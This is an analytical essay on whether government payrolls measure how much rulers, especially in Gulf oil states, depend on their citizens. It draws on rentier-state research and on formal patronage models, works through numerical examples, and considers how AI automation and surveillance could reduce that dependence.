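# Public employment as a measure of how much a state depends on its citizens

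## What a government payroll can and cannot show

Public employment is work that people do for the state in return for a wage, such as teaching in a state school, assessing taxes, guarding a border or working in a ministry. Its size is one of the easier things to find out about a government. Rulers who need many citizens to run the state have a reason to keep those citizens content, because they could stop working. The number of people on the payroll can therefore seem to measure how much the rulers need them.

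A government's payroll can grow while its need for its citizens' work shrinks. A ministry might hire three hundred more citizens every year and, over the same period, buy software, sign contracts with foreign firms and close half its counters. Each year it would need its citizens' work less, but someone who looked only at the payroll would conclude that it needed their work more. The oil monarchies of the Gulf have run ministries much like this for decades.

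### How oil income turned into public jobs

Economists use the word rent for income that comes from owning something, such as an oil field, rather than from working. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern sense in 1970, writing about Iran. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, built on Mahdavy's work and named four features of such a state: rents dominate the economy, the rents come from abroad, only a few people take part in producing the wealth, and the government is the main recipient. The foreign source matters because domestic rents have to be paid out of a productive economy at home. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by Beblawi's figures, 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil, which supplied more than 90 per cent of government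 revenue. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, distinguished productive states, which live off the domestic economy, from allocative states, which mainly hand out money from abroad.

Kuwait probably led the Gulf in distributing oil income to citizens. In the early 1950s its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, decided to share part of this income, and one of his first methods was to buy land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value. Public jobs reached far more people. Beblawi describes the government as the "ultimate employer". By his account, citizens without a business or a private job could expect a government job and usually got one, and many of these civil servants saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

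Oil paid for all this but does not seem to have been the whole cause. Hertog (2017), in *The Political Economy of Distribution in the Middle East*, traces mass public hiring in the region to republics such as Egypt, Syria and Algeria, whose leaders tried to guarantee every citizen a government job. From the 1950s on, the monarchies were competing with Arab nationalism for their subjects' allegiance, and Hertog thinks this competition probably pushed them to match the republics. Oil states in sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia, which faced no such rivalry, tend to have smaller state apparatuses.

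Hertog reports that more than half of citizens work for the government in every member of the Gulf Cooperation Council (the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf, or GCC) except Bahrain. Winckler writes in *The consequences of the GCC rentier nature on the labor markets* that in 2011 citizens made up 0.5 per cent of Qatar's private workforce. Winckler also argues that Gulf governments decide how many citizens to hire mainly for political reasons, even where the extra hiring amounts to hidden unemployment. Kuwait let men retire from public service after 20 years and women after 15, which could mean retiring in their forties. Winckler explains early retirement across the Gulf as a way of making room for new recruits, which suggests that these governments were not short of workers.

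None of this shows that most Gulf public jobs are empty. Beblawi adds that these governments provide real schools, hospitals and defence, often of good quality, and people have to staff them. Hertog says only that much anecdotal evidence points to some surplus. In *Anatomy of an Oil-Based Welfare State*, El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal judge that Kuwait has used its oil wealth successfully for its citizens' benefit, but they also count public employment among the policies that have produced substantial distortions and inefficiencies. The size of the surplus remains an open question, and the payroll total cannot show it.

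### Two ways for rulers to depend on people

Part of the confusion comes from the word "depend", which covers two different relations.

Functional dependence is how much of what rulers need done would stop if a group of people stopped working and could not soon be replaced. Air traffic controllers are the standard case: there are few of them, their training takes years, and when they walk out the planes stay on the ground. Political dependence is how much rulers must give citizens to keep their support or avoid a revolt. A ruler may have no use at all for the work of ten thousand young graduates and still be afraid of what they would do without a salary. (Taxes are a third tie, since a state that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to care whether they earn.)

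In the Gulf, how much a government depends on people's work can differ widely from how much it owes them politically. Winckler reports that foreigners fill the vast majority of professional occupations there, in both the public and private sectors. Foreigners may live in the country only while they have a sponsor. For public employees, the sponsor is the ministry or agency that employs them, and they must leave if it withdraws its sponsorship. A Gulf government can therefore depend heavily on its foreign engineers as a group while owing them very little politically. It can also owe its citizens a great deal even if it depends rather lightly on their work. A payroll that combines foreigners and citizens doesn't show this difference.

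Minimum staffing, the smallest number of people who could keep a government function running, is also a better measure of functional dependence than the size of the payroll. Suppose a permit office has 400 employees. Of their jobs, 150 are needed, in the sense that somebody would miss the work, such as answering queries, checking difficult files and catching mistakes. In an emergency, 60 people could keep issuing permits, slowly and with more errors, so minimum staffing is 60. The office then installs a system that handles routine applications, and minimum staffing falls to 15. In the same year the government, worried about unemployment, sends the office 50 new graduates, so the payroll grows by an eighth even though minimum staffing has fallen by three quarters.

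How much the government depends on the office's remaining 15 staff also varies with how long it would take to replace them, so its dependence has not necessarily fallen to a quarter of what it was. If they are the only people who understand the system, and training others would take two years, those 15 could stop the permits by themselves, which no 15 people could have done before. If a contractor could replace them within a week, they have hardly any leverage. Minimum staffing therefore has to be considered alongside an estimate of how long replacement would take.

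### Why people who worry about AI care about this

Interest in the question has grown because of an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that elections are only the visible part of what keeps governments attentive to their citizens. The paper argues that states have also needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and that this need has pushed rulers towards things citizens want, such as mass schooling and political rights. Even a totalitarian state must staff its security services with people, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI could take over much of the administration, the policing and the work that yields taxes. According to the paper, a state that no longer needed people for these things would face weaker consequences for ignoring them and might become less responsive, even if it still held elections.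 The paper offers rentier states as an existing example of what happens when the need is weak.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the point to dictators, who now need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and hold off uprisings, but would not if obedient AI systems performed the key functions.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power and finds that they repeatedly did so when they needed something from the population. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when states wanted large armies of willing soldiers. Voting rights also widened as industrialists came to rely more on educated workers, though von Knebel concedes that no single factory owner had much reason to favour schooling, since it pays off over decades and spreads its benefits widely. This evidence is largely about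 timing, so it makes the link between need and concessions plausible but doesn't show how strong the link is or how fast it would weaken.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a stronger claim in *The intelligence curse*. They argue that powerful people and institutions look after ordinary people because ordinary people produce a return or can threaten their hold on power. Rulers who get their return from oil have no incentive to pay ordinary citizens now or invest in them for the future. AI, they argue, would put every government in that position.

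Gulf oil rulers have spent half a century putting more than half their citizens on salaries, which is hard to explain if the rulers of rentier states have no incentive to pay ordinary people. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, goes further. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. For Oman, at least, the evidence suggests otherwise. Child mortality there fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines anywhere, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023).

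Eibl and Hertog also offer an explanation based on political dependence. When Oman struck oil in the mid-1960s, its ruler, Sultan Said, behaved much as Drago and Laine would predict. The 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Said thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". But an insurgency in the southern region of Dhofar had by then become a movement to overthrow the government, and in 1970 a second group began attacks in the north. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed Said with British backing. Total spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oman had the same oil after the coup and still didn't need its citizens' taxes, but the danger of losing power had grown.

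Oman is only one case, and its British advisers were unusually influential, so Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world that faced a serious movement against the regime with similar countries that did not. In oil-rich states where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years. The results for primary enrolment were mixed, and separatist movements had no comparable effect. These findings concern schooling and health. Eibl and Hertog mention public employment as another way to win over a population, but they did not measure it because the data are poorer, so extending their result to payrolls is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

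Drago and Laine respond to this work. A regime that bought off its people under threat can go back to repression, they argue, and AI surveillance and cheap drones may remove the threat altogether. In the terms used here, AI could reduce political dependence as well as functional dependence. That may well be right, and it is the more worrying possibility. But Eibl and Hertog argue that benefits are hard to withdraw once people have them, because withdrawal gives opponents something to rally around. A government might therefore go on paying salaries for years after it had stopped needing the work and largely stopped fearing the workers, which would make the payroll among the last things to change.

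A state can also employ many of its citizens and look after them well while leaving them very little power. Beblawi observed that Gulf citizens, who paid almost no tax, made far fewer demands for political participation. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about the loss of influence, and the Gulf offers no reassurance about that.

### Patronage jobs that somebody has to do

Someone hired through politics may or may not do needed work, but writers on public employment often assume that nobody needs the job. Patronage hiring means giving public jobs in return for loyalty, votes or quiet. A needed job is one whose work the rulers or the public would miss. A surplus job is one beyond what the work requires, whatever the reason it was created.

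| | Needed job | Surplus job |
|---|---|---|
| Political hiring | A party loyalist who teaches a full class of thirty children | A supporter's nephew with a desk in a ministry and nothing to do |
| Merit hiring | A nurse who won the post in an open competition and runs a night ward | A graduate with good marks who joins an office that already has twice the staff it can use |

Someone hired for political loyalty may still do necessary work. If a teacher hired this way stays at home, thirty children go untaught and their parents complain the same day. A reformer who cut her job as a patronage post would leave the school without a teacher it needs.

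The graduate in the overstaffed office matters more for the Gulf and for the Arab republics. Hertog notes that Arab governments recruit on formal credentials, and suggests that this has drawn students towards whatever degree will qualify them for a public post. A government can run such a system with perfect fairness, ranking every applicant by marks, and still produce thousands of jobs that contain no work. In that case the politics lies in the decision to create the posts, while the choice of who fills them is clean. The rows of the table concern only the choice of person. (Why a ruler would hand out a job when a cheque would be simpler is a separate puzzle, for which economists have built formal models.)

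So evidence about how a government hires its employees does not show whether it needs them, or vice versa. A department filled with a governor's allies may still do useful work, and a fairly run entrance examination may select people for jobs that nobody needs done.

### Three headcounts

Oman and Equatorial Guinea compare well because they had similar oil and gas income, slightly above 8,000 dollars per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Autocrats who took power in the 1970s ruled both countries throughout that period. Yet Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's state as still barely developed outside the security services, with the president's small entourage monopolising the oil money. Infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

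Oman's government payroll probably overstates its rulers' functional dependence on citizens and is better evidence of their political dependence. Headcount alone would suggest that Oman's rulers need their citizens' work and Equatorial Guinea's rulers do not. Oman did need teachers and clerks in the 1970s, when it was building a state from almost nothing, and Winckler treats it as a partial exception in the Gulf because many Omanis work for themselves in farming and fishing. But both countries got their revenue from oil, and the best available explanation for Oman's generosity is that its rulers had faced a revolt.

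In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, a headcount understates the ruler's dependence on the people he employs. The civil service is tiny, and he has few soldiers and police, but he depends heavily on each of them because together they could quickly remove him from power. A headcount doesn't measure how much he needs each person.

In Sweden and Denmark, between a quarter and a third of all workers have public employers, a very high share for rich countries though lower than the share of citizens on Gulf payrolls. Many of them are nurses, teachers, childcare staff and carers for the elderly. If the childcare staff stopped work, parents would have to stay at home, including a fair number of tax officials and doctors, and the income taxes that pay for these services would start to fall. Some Nordic public jobs are surely surplus too, but Sweden very likely depends more on its public workers than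 Oman does, even though it would rank lower on headcount alone.

### The order in which to measure

A better measure than a headcount would require answering the questions roughly in this order, because each answer depends on the one before it.

1. Count who is on the payroll. This means separating citizens from foreigners, deciding whether soldiers and the staff of state companies belong in the total, and striking out ghost workers, the names that belong to nobody who works there.
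2. Find out which jobs are needed, and estimate minimum staffing for each function and the time it would take to replace the people who provide it.
3. Find out separately how people got their posts. Doing this before the second step invites the mistake of treating every political hire as idle.
4. Compare the estimates with what happened when public employees did stop working, in strikes or mass departures. If a ministry lost a third of its staff and nobody noticed, that is better evidence than any job description.
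5. Track how much of the administration AI carries out. An estimate that AI could do half of a clerk's tasks is not enough. The figure to look for is the number of cases a machine decides and completes with no official approving them first, along with whether the government still has the staff, records and skills to take the work back.
6. Only then put the payroll and the automation figures side by side, for the same functions and the same years.

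The last step should look for the pattern in the invented permit office, where each year more citizens draw salaries but fewer do work that would stop without them. The United Arab Emirates is an obvious place to look, since it has a public payroll typical of the Gulf and a government programme to bring AI into its ministries.

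## Why rulers create jobs they do not need filled

A surplus job is an expensive way to give somebody money, because the government pays for an office as well as a salary, and the employee could have been doing something useful elsewhere. Hertog (2014) suggested that the Gulf monarchies instead pay every adult citizen a cash grant, roughly as Alaska does with its resource income, and recruit more selectively. This would be a strong proposal if the aim were only to share out oil money, but rulers may get something from a job that they can't get from a grant. Economists have modeled this benefit, and their models also give some idea of how many surplus jobs a ruler will create and what would make the ruler stop.

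### What a job does that a cheque can't

A politician who promises a voter money after the election has no reason to pay once the votes are in, and the voter, who knows this, has no reason to believe the promise. Robinson and Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, argue that promising a job avoids this problem. Employers who can't watch their staff all day often do best to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they slack. A politician who hires the voter on these terms will want to keep paying the generous salary, so the voter can believe the promise. The job also goes to one chosen person, and a government can take it away, so it ties the holder's future income to a particular politician staying in power, which a past cash payment does not do.

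Read strictly, this argument applies only to jobs that involve some real work, because nobody needs to pay extra to stop an employee from slacking if the employee has nothing to do. It fits an overpaid customs officer much better than a supporter's nephew who is given a job with no duties.

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005), in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, rely on loyalty within groups instead. Their politicians care somewhat about their own group, which might be a party, a clan or an ethnic group, and losing a job is painful. After an election the winner keeps the public employees who belong to the winner's group and sacks the rest, so employees have a strong reason to vote for whoever hired them. In a 2013 note of the same title, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier admitted that they had wrongly applied the loss from being sacked to people who never had a public job. With that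 corrected, the original model works only if something else explains why winners keep their group's employees, and they suggested Robinson and Verdier's explanation as a candidate. Their main results still hold in a simpler model that assumes winners keep these employees.

One job can also bring in more than one supporter. Robinson and colleagues cite Judith Chubb's study of the Christian Democrats in Sicily, in which she writes that "a job signifies a vote and vice versa" and that a single public employee could deliver the votes of a circle of relatives and friends.

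These accounts fit the Gulf less well than they fit Sicily. A job ties its holder to the ruler only if the holder expects a different government to abolish it. But the Arab republics promised jobs to everyone before the monarchies did, so a Kuwaiti clerk in the 1960s had little reason to think he would lose his job in a republican revolution. The tie is probably stronger for people whose jobs no successor would want to keep, such as officers in a royal guard.

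### What a lasting oil boom does to hiring

In the model of Robinson and colleagues, a ruler gets income from a natural resource and must win an election to stay in office for a second period. Before the election, the ruler decides how much of the resource to sell and how many people to hire. Each hire raises the chance of winning, and the ruler keeps whatever income is left after paying salaries. The people hired produce nothing, but they would have produced something in a private job, so each hire reduces the country's output.

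One more job costs the ruler a salary now and, if the ruler wins, the same salary again later. In return it slightly raises the chance of enjoying the resource income that remains after the election. The ruler goes on hiring until the cost and the benefit are equal:

(1 + Π)W = Π′(F − WG)

W is the salary, G is the share of voters on the payroll, Π is the ruler's chance of winning, Π′ is the rate at which hiring raises that chance, and F is the resource income per voter left for the second period.

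Some invented numbers show what a boom does. Let the salary be $30,000. With no patronage hiring the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and hiring another 1 per cent of voters adds one percentage point. If future income is $51,000 per voter, the ruler hires 10 per cent of voters and has a 60 per cent chance. An extra job then costs $30,000 now plus a 60 per cent chance of another $30,000, or $48,000 in all, which is exactly what it brings in. If a lasting rise in the oil price lifts future income to $57,000, the ruler hires 20 per cent. (This treats the rate of pumping as fixed. In the full model the ruler, now likelier to stay in office, also leaves more oil for later, which makes office more valuable still.)

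A temporary boom has the opposite effect. If the price is high only before the election, the ruler pumps more oil now and leaves less for afterwards, so winning is worth less and the ruler hires fewer people. In this model, rulers do more patronage hiring when they expect to control more income in future.

These results also hold without elections. In their earlier paper, Robinson and colleagues replace the voters with a smaller group whose support a dictator needs to stay in power. An extra public job raises the dictator's chance of staying in power by as much as it raised the elected politician's chance of winning.

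They also conclude that strict hiring on merit would end this practice, because the ruler could no longer direct jobs to supporters. This makes the model hard to apply to the Gulf, where governments hire largely on formal credentials and still seem to have more staff than they need. Explaining those payrolls requires a model in which the ruler doesn't care who gets the jobs.

### How many jobs keep citizens quiet

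*The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries* (Ali and Elbadawi, 2012) models a ruling elite that receives a rent R and faces N identical citizens. The elite creates L public jobs at a wage w and gives them out at random. Citizens see how many jobs there are and decide whether to revolt. With probability p the revolt succeeds and they share the rent. If it fails, they get nothing. Citizens without a public job also get nothing, because the model has no private economy.

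A citizen who stays quiet has a chance of L/N of getting a job that pays w, which is worth wL/N on average. A citizen who revolts can expect pR/N. So citizens stay quiet if

wL/N ≥ pR/N

The elite has no reason to hire more people than this requires. It therefore picks the number of jobs, L*, at which the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives the share of citizens on the payroll:

L*/N = (p/w)(R/N)

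Suppose the rent is $12,000 per citizen, close to the Gulf median that Ali and Elbadawi report for 2000 to 2007, the wage is $30,000, and a revolt succeeds with probability p = 0.5. Revolting is then worth $6,000 to each citizen on average. A one-in-five chance of a $30,000 job is also worth $6,000, so the elite has to employ 20 per cent of citizens. If p drops to 0.25, revolting is worth only $3,000, and the elite can halve the payroll to 10 per cent of citizens regardless of how much work there is.

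The calculation fixes the total wage bill, which is the fraction p of the rent, but not the number of jobs. Employing one citizen in ten at $60,000 would keep the peace as well as employing one in five at $30,000. Ali and Elbadawi hold the wage constant to avoid this ambiguity, but real governments can change it. A ruler could halve the number of surplus jobs, double the pay, and depend on citizens' goodwill as much as before. The wage bill is therefore a better starting point than the headcount for measuring political dependence.

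Ali and Elbadawi's model has some fairly serious weaknesses as an explanation of why rulers create jobs. The jobs in it produce nothing, and Ali and Elbadawi describe the size of the public sector as "a metaphor for the extent of redistribution". The algebra would be the same if the elite handed out something other than jobs. The model is therefore about how much rulers have to give away, and we need something like Robinson and Verdier's argument to explain why they give it away as jobs.

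The model also assumes away the main reason people who hate their government don't revolt: each of them would rather let somebody else take the risk. Because the citizens are identical and make the same decision, either everyone revolts or nobody does. Another problem is that somebody who has already missed out on a job ought to have nothing to lose by revolting. Ali and Elbadawi answer this by imagining that the game repeats and a new group of citizens gets jobs each time, which works only as long as those still waiting have a realistic hope of getting one.

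On average, the elite gains nothing by preventing the revolt. In the example with p at 0.5, paying the salaries leaves it $6,000 per citizen for certain. If it hired nobody, it would face a revolt and keep $12,000 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages $6,000. Ali and Elbadawi note that an elite that disliked risk would prefer to pay. That assumption seems reasonable, since rulers who lose a revolution tend to lose more than their income.

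### When repression is cheaper than salaries

In an extended version, the elite can also pay for a security apparatus, which reduces the chance of a successful revolt from p to q. Ali and Elbadawi set its cost as a fraction c of the rent because armed men who could seize the oil will want pay in proportion to what they could seize. They also replace the citizens' share of the rent after a successful revolt with a fixed amount D, the value citizens expect a democracy to have for them.

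Without the apparatus, the elite must spend pD per citizen on salaries. With it, salaries cost only qD, but security costs c times R/N. Repression is therefore the better buy when

R/N < (p − q)D/c

Let D be $8,000, p 0.5, q 0.2 and c 0.2. The dividing line is then $12,000 per citizen. A state with $11,000 builds the security apparatus and, at a wage of $30,000, employs about 5 per cent of its citizens. A state with $15,000 does without it and employs about 13 per cent. The richer state is gentler because its security forces would cost more, while the price of keeping its citizens quiet is the same. (For much poorer states the model gives several possible outcomes, including revolt.)

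This is how Ali and Elbadawi explain why the Gulf monarchies are less repressive than populous oil states such as Algeria and Iraq. They use an index of torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment that runs from 0 (most repressive) to 8 (least repressive). The median Gulf state scored 6.1 and the median populous Arab oil state 2.8.

But real rulers often spend on both benefits and repression. Eibl and Hertog found that physical repression rose after serious challenges to a regime in every type of country they studied, including the oil-rich ones that went on to expand welfare. In Oman in 1975, Qaboos still spent 45 per cent of his budget on defence and security, though that budget was much larger than his father's. Hertog reports in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (2023) that Bahrain's defence and interior ministries and National Guard together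 account for 55.4 per cent of all public wage spending. The model does not allow for a Bahraini policeman's salary, which is both a benefit to one citizen and part of the cost of controlling others.

### What the wage figures can support

In the basic model, the probability p equals a country's public wage bill divided by its rent. For the Gulf, the medians in Ali and Elbadawi give about 0.5, which looks plausible. But the same division gives 4.4 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 5.2 for the Netherlands alone. Since a probability can't be larger than 1, the model can't be literally true.

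Dutch public employees mostly teach, nurse, police and administer, and taxes pay for them. The model contains only surplus jobs, but the wage bill covers needed jobs as well as any surplus ones. This makes the Gulf figure unreliable too, although it looks sensible. If half of a Gulf state's wage bill pays for work that people would miss, the p implied by the rest is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and if four fifths does, it is 0.1. Choosing between these values requires knowing which jobs are needed. The Gulf ratio is also rough. For the United Arab Emirates it is 0.59 in the figures for 2000 to 2007, whose notes give rents and wages in different units, and 0.18 in the averages for 1970 to 2007.

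Ali and Elbadawi also test the theory statistically, using 1,109 yearly observations of countries from 1970 to 2007. They have too little data on the number of public employees, so they use the public wage bill per person instead. This wage bill rises with a country's rent per person, even after allowing for openness to trade, which other economists had proposed as the reason some countries have large governments.

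The effect is small, though. Ali and Elbadawi write that an extra dollar of rent adds about 10 cents to the wage bill, but they measured both in logarithms, so their coefficient of 0.10 means that a 10 per cent rise in rent goes with a rise of about 1 per cent in the wage bill. For a Gulf state with a rent of $12,000 and a wage bill of $6,000 per citizen, that is about 5 cents for each extra dollar of rent. The basic model also predicts that the wage bill will rise with rent, but in full proportion, so a 10 per cent rise in rent would raise the wage bill by 10 per cent.

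The evidence on p is worse. Ali and Elbadawi estimate each country's yearly chance of regime change, which they define as a move of three points or more, in either direction, on a 20-point scale of democracy. A dictator tightening his grip can therefore count as regime change, just as a popular revolt can. They find that public wages are lower where regime change is likelier, which is the opposite of what the basic model predicts, since a higher p there means more jobs. They treat their estimate as a stand-in for p − q, the amount by which repression reduces the danger, and in the extended model a larger p − q does lead rulers to prefer repression to hiring. That reading is possible, but it relies heavily on a single estimate. The idea that rulers hire more people when a revolt is likelier to succeed needs other evidence.

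### Whether surplus jobs are a sign of dependence

Excluding surplus jobs from the payroll count would discard evidence of political dependence, because in the model a ruler with nothing to fear (p = 0) creates no jobs.

Eibl and Hertog found that revolt threats in oil states were linked to welfare when they came from left-wing movements, but not when they came from the small mixed group of religious and far-right movements. They thought short-lived protests were unlikely to change policy for long.

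The Saudi hiring wave of 2011 suggests that even a brief threat of unrest can be enough to make rulers create jobs. As uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi security forces prevented protests planned for 11 March. A week later King Abdullah spoke on television and issued decrees that, Reuters reported, included 60,000 new security jobs in the interior ministry. *Arab spring and labor markets* reports that state employees also got two months' extra salary and a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals a month, and calls the package a "rentier-reaction" to the danger that the uprising in Bahrain would spread. One bank put the cost of the social benefits at $93 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits*. In PR Newswire's *King Abdullah Announces New Initiatives to Improve Welfare Services for Saudis* (2011), the Saudi ambassador in Washington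 credited the king's commitment to his people. He may be right, but the timing suggests that the fear of unrest also mattered.

When Omanis protested in 2011 for jobs, higher pay and democratic reforms, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 government jobs and $390 a month for the unemployed, and gave lawmaking powers to councils that had previously only advised him, according to VOA's *Protests across the Arab world*. Smaller protests began in the port of Sohar in 2021. Days later, his successor announced a programme for 32,000 jobs, some of them in private firms, according to the Middle East Democracy Center's *Oman's new sultan sees first labor protests*. Given the timing, both sultans were probably trying to calm the protests rather than fill vacancies in their ministries.

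Hertog points out that the hiring of 2011 raised the cost of Gulf payrolls for the long term. In September 2016 Saudi Arabia tried to save money by cutting state employees' allowances and reducing ministers' pay by 20 per cent. Less than a year later King Salman restored the allowances by decree, as CIPD reported in a news round-up headed *UAE's tourism sector expected to create 18,000 new jobs next year*. About two thirds of employed Saudis work for the government, so the cut had affected a large part of the population. Either a better budget or fear of discontent could explain the reversal, and the decree alone is not enough to tell which. Still, the speed of the reversal suggests that the government did not feel free to ignore its employees.

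So there is a good case that surplus jobs are a sign of political dependence. How good a measure they are is another matter.

Public employees also depend on the state. Bryn Rosenfeld argues in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), a book on the post-Soviet countries, that middle-class people who work for the state are less inclined to support democracy than those who work elsewhere. Rulers may have to hire people to keep them quiet, but once hired, those people have a salary to lose. The size of the payroll therefore reflects both what rulers had to pay and how many citizens they now have a hold over. If that hold is strong enough, a ruler with a large payroll could have little left to fear from citizens.

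Not every public job wins goodwill, either. The political scientist Nimah Mazaheri and colleagues surveyed about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis in April and May 2018. Khan reports in *Seminar Summary — Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* that, among public employees, only those who worked in a ministry rated the government's performance more highly than other citizens did. Public employees outside the ministries took a more negative view. Mazaheri suggested that some of them, such as those who work in the courts, see more of the waste and corruption. Ministry employees also tend to be older, richer, better educated and male, so their position in society, rather than the job, may make them content. Even so, if rulers created public jobs to win admiration, they wasted much of the money. They may instead have wanted people to stay quiet, which people can do without admiring the government.

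What damages the simple picture most, I would say if a reference work allowed it, is who gets left out.

In Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil income per citizen than their neighbours, young people have lost their parents' near-guarantee of a government job. Hertog explains that deficits have held public wage spending roughly flat while the number of working-age citizens keeps growing. Those who don't get government jobs must compete with low-paid migrants for private work. In 2022, the median Bahraini employee earned 733 dinars a month in government and 462 in the private sector, where more than a third of Bahrainis earned less than 350.

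The model predicts part of this. As the population grows, the rent per citizen falls, and so does the share of citizens a ruler employs. But in the model all citizens share the loss equally, while these governments have protected existing employees and turned away newcomers. Protesters across the region have typically demanded government jobs or help in finding better private ones, so the people left out are the ones with reason to cause unrest. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog 2025) describes them as a new and politically consequential social class. Their existence casts doubt on Ali and Elbadawi's assumption that everyone without a job can still hope for one.

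Bahrain's rulers distributed government jobs unevenly from the start. Shia citizens were the first to lose access to them, and the security forces are almost exclusively Sunni, although the main opposition movement had its roots in the Shia working class. The rulers gave security jobs mostly to the group they trusted to defend them rather than the group most likely to rebel. This looks much more like Robinson and colleagues' politician, who hires from one side, than an elite handing out jobs at random. Such a payroll does show that rulers depend politically on citizens, but only on some of them.

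### If AI makes revolt less likely to succeed

Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make rulers much safer from their own people, which means a lower p in the basic model. With a rent of $12,000 and a wage of $30,000, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the necessary payroll from 20 per cent of citizens to 2 per cent.

In the extended model, a state can also come to need fewer employees just because repression becomes cheaper. The state with $15,000 per citizen, for example, preferred jobs to police. If software halves the cost of the security apparatus, from 20 to 10 per cent of the rent, the dividing line between preferring police and preferring jobs rises from $12,000 to $24,000 per citizen. The state now prefers police, and the share of citizens it needs to employ drops from about 13 per cent to about 5, even though the police are no more effective than before. Automation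 might also weaken the reason security costs so much, because drones don't have to be given a share of the oil, although the people who control them might still demand one.

However, automated repression makes mistakes, and these hurt rulers when opponents are rare. Suppose a country of a million adults has 1,000 people organising against the government. A system that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will pick out 950 organisers and nearly 10,000 people who have done nothing. If the government arrests them all, it punishes about ten harmless people for each opponent. In the model, people decide whether to revolt by comparing it with staying quiet, which is now no longer safe. Rulers who punish at random would therefore have to offer more to keep the peace. People who know that a machine is monitoring them also hide what they think, which leaves the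 system with less data to learn from.

These errors seem more likely to slow the fall in p than to prevent it. A government can use such a system to decide whom to investigate rather than whom to arrest, and better systems will flag fewer innocent people. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and a ruler who trusted the system too much could end up less safe than before.

If p does fall, the model predicts a smaller patronage payroll. Rulers would probably not start by sacking people, because that would give those people a grievance. They could instead stop hiring their employees' children, or pay employees to leave. Saudi Arabia has introduced a "golden handshake" scheme to move citizens out of the public sector, DW reports, and poorer Gulf states are hiring fewer young people because they can't afford them. These changes don't require AI, so a shrinking payroll in those countries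 would be weak evidence that their rulers feel safer. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have more money to keep hiring, so a fall there would be harder to blame on the budget. Emiratis interviewed for *Reforms or deforms* (2025) already describe a push out of secure public jobs and into precarious private ones.

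## Counting who is on the payroll

A government can employ fewer of its own citizens even as its payroll grows. At the end of 2025, Kuwait's government employed about 8,000 more people than a year earlier, but about 8,000 fewer Kuwaitis. Foreigners made up the difference, and some of them may be people whose Kuwaiti citizenship the government had just withdrawn.

So whoever does the counting has to settle what to include before starting, and then include the same things every year.

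### What to include

The simplest figure is the headcount, the number of people who hold a public job. Full-time equivalents count hours instead, so two half-time nurses count as one. If a hospital replaces 40 half-time nurses with 20 full-time ones, its headcount falls by 20 but it gets the same amount of nursing. The difference matters in the Netherlands, where many public employees work part-time. Full-time equivalents are better for measuring how much work the state gets from people, while the headcount is better for measuring how many people could refuse to do that work.

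The wage bill is useful for judging political dependence, but it is a poor measure of how many people work for the state, because it increases when pay rises as well as when the state hires more people.

The next choice is which employers to count. A count of central government alone would fall by tens of thousands if a country moved its schools from a ministry to the municipalities, even though the same teachers were still on the public payroll. It is safer to count the whole public sector and list state-owned companies in a separate column. Soldiers and police need a separate column too, because some governments include them in their totals and others don't.

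Cleaners, guards and programmers who work in a ministry but are paid by a contractor normally count as private employees. Outsourcing therefore reduces the public headcount without reducing the work the ministry needs people to do.

Estimates of functional dependence should exclude pensioners because they do no work that could stop, though rulers may have good political reasons to keep paying them. Including them by accident can greatly inflate the count. In Halabja, the smallest governorate in Iraq's Kurdistan Region, 15,334 people receive public pay. Nearly 63 per cent of them are civilian pensioners and only 20 per cent are active civil servants, according to Peregraf's *The Cost of a Payroll State*, so treating all 15,334 as civil servants would overstate the number by a factor of five.

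To compare countries, a researcher also has to choose what to divide the number of public employees by. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, of whom 7 million farm or trade for themselves and 1 million work for the state. The state then employs 10 per cent of all workers but 33 per cent of wage earners. For a question about citizens, the natural choice is the share of working citizens whom the state employs. But this share leaves out citizens who can't find work, so it hardly changes if a government stops recruiting and discouraged graduates stay at home. The share of all working-age citizens whom the state employs is therefore worth calculating as well.

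### The international datasets

The widest collection of such figures is the Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators, which has 302 indicators for 202 economies, according to the World Bank's *Global Program for Improving Public Administration Performance*. Its compilers use individual answers to labour force and household surveys to calculate figures such as the proportion of public employees with degrees and the gap between public and private pay. The World Bank's catalogue entry adds that they supplement the surveys with administrative data. When the World Bank released the second version, it explained that the data also broke public employment down by industry and occupation. This makes it easier to tell a country with many teachers from one with many clerks.

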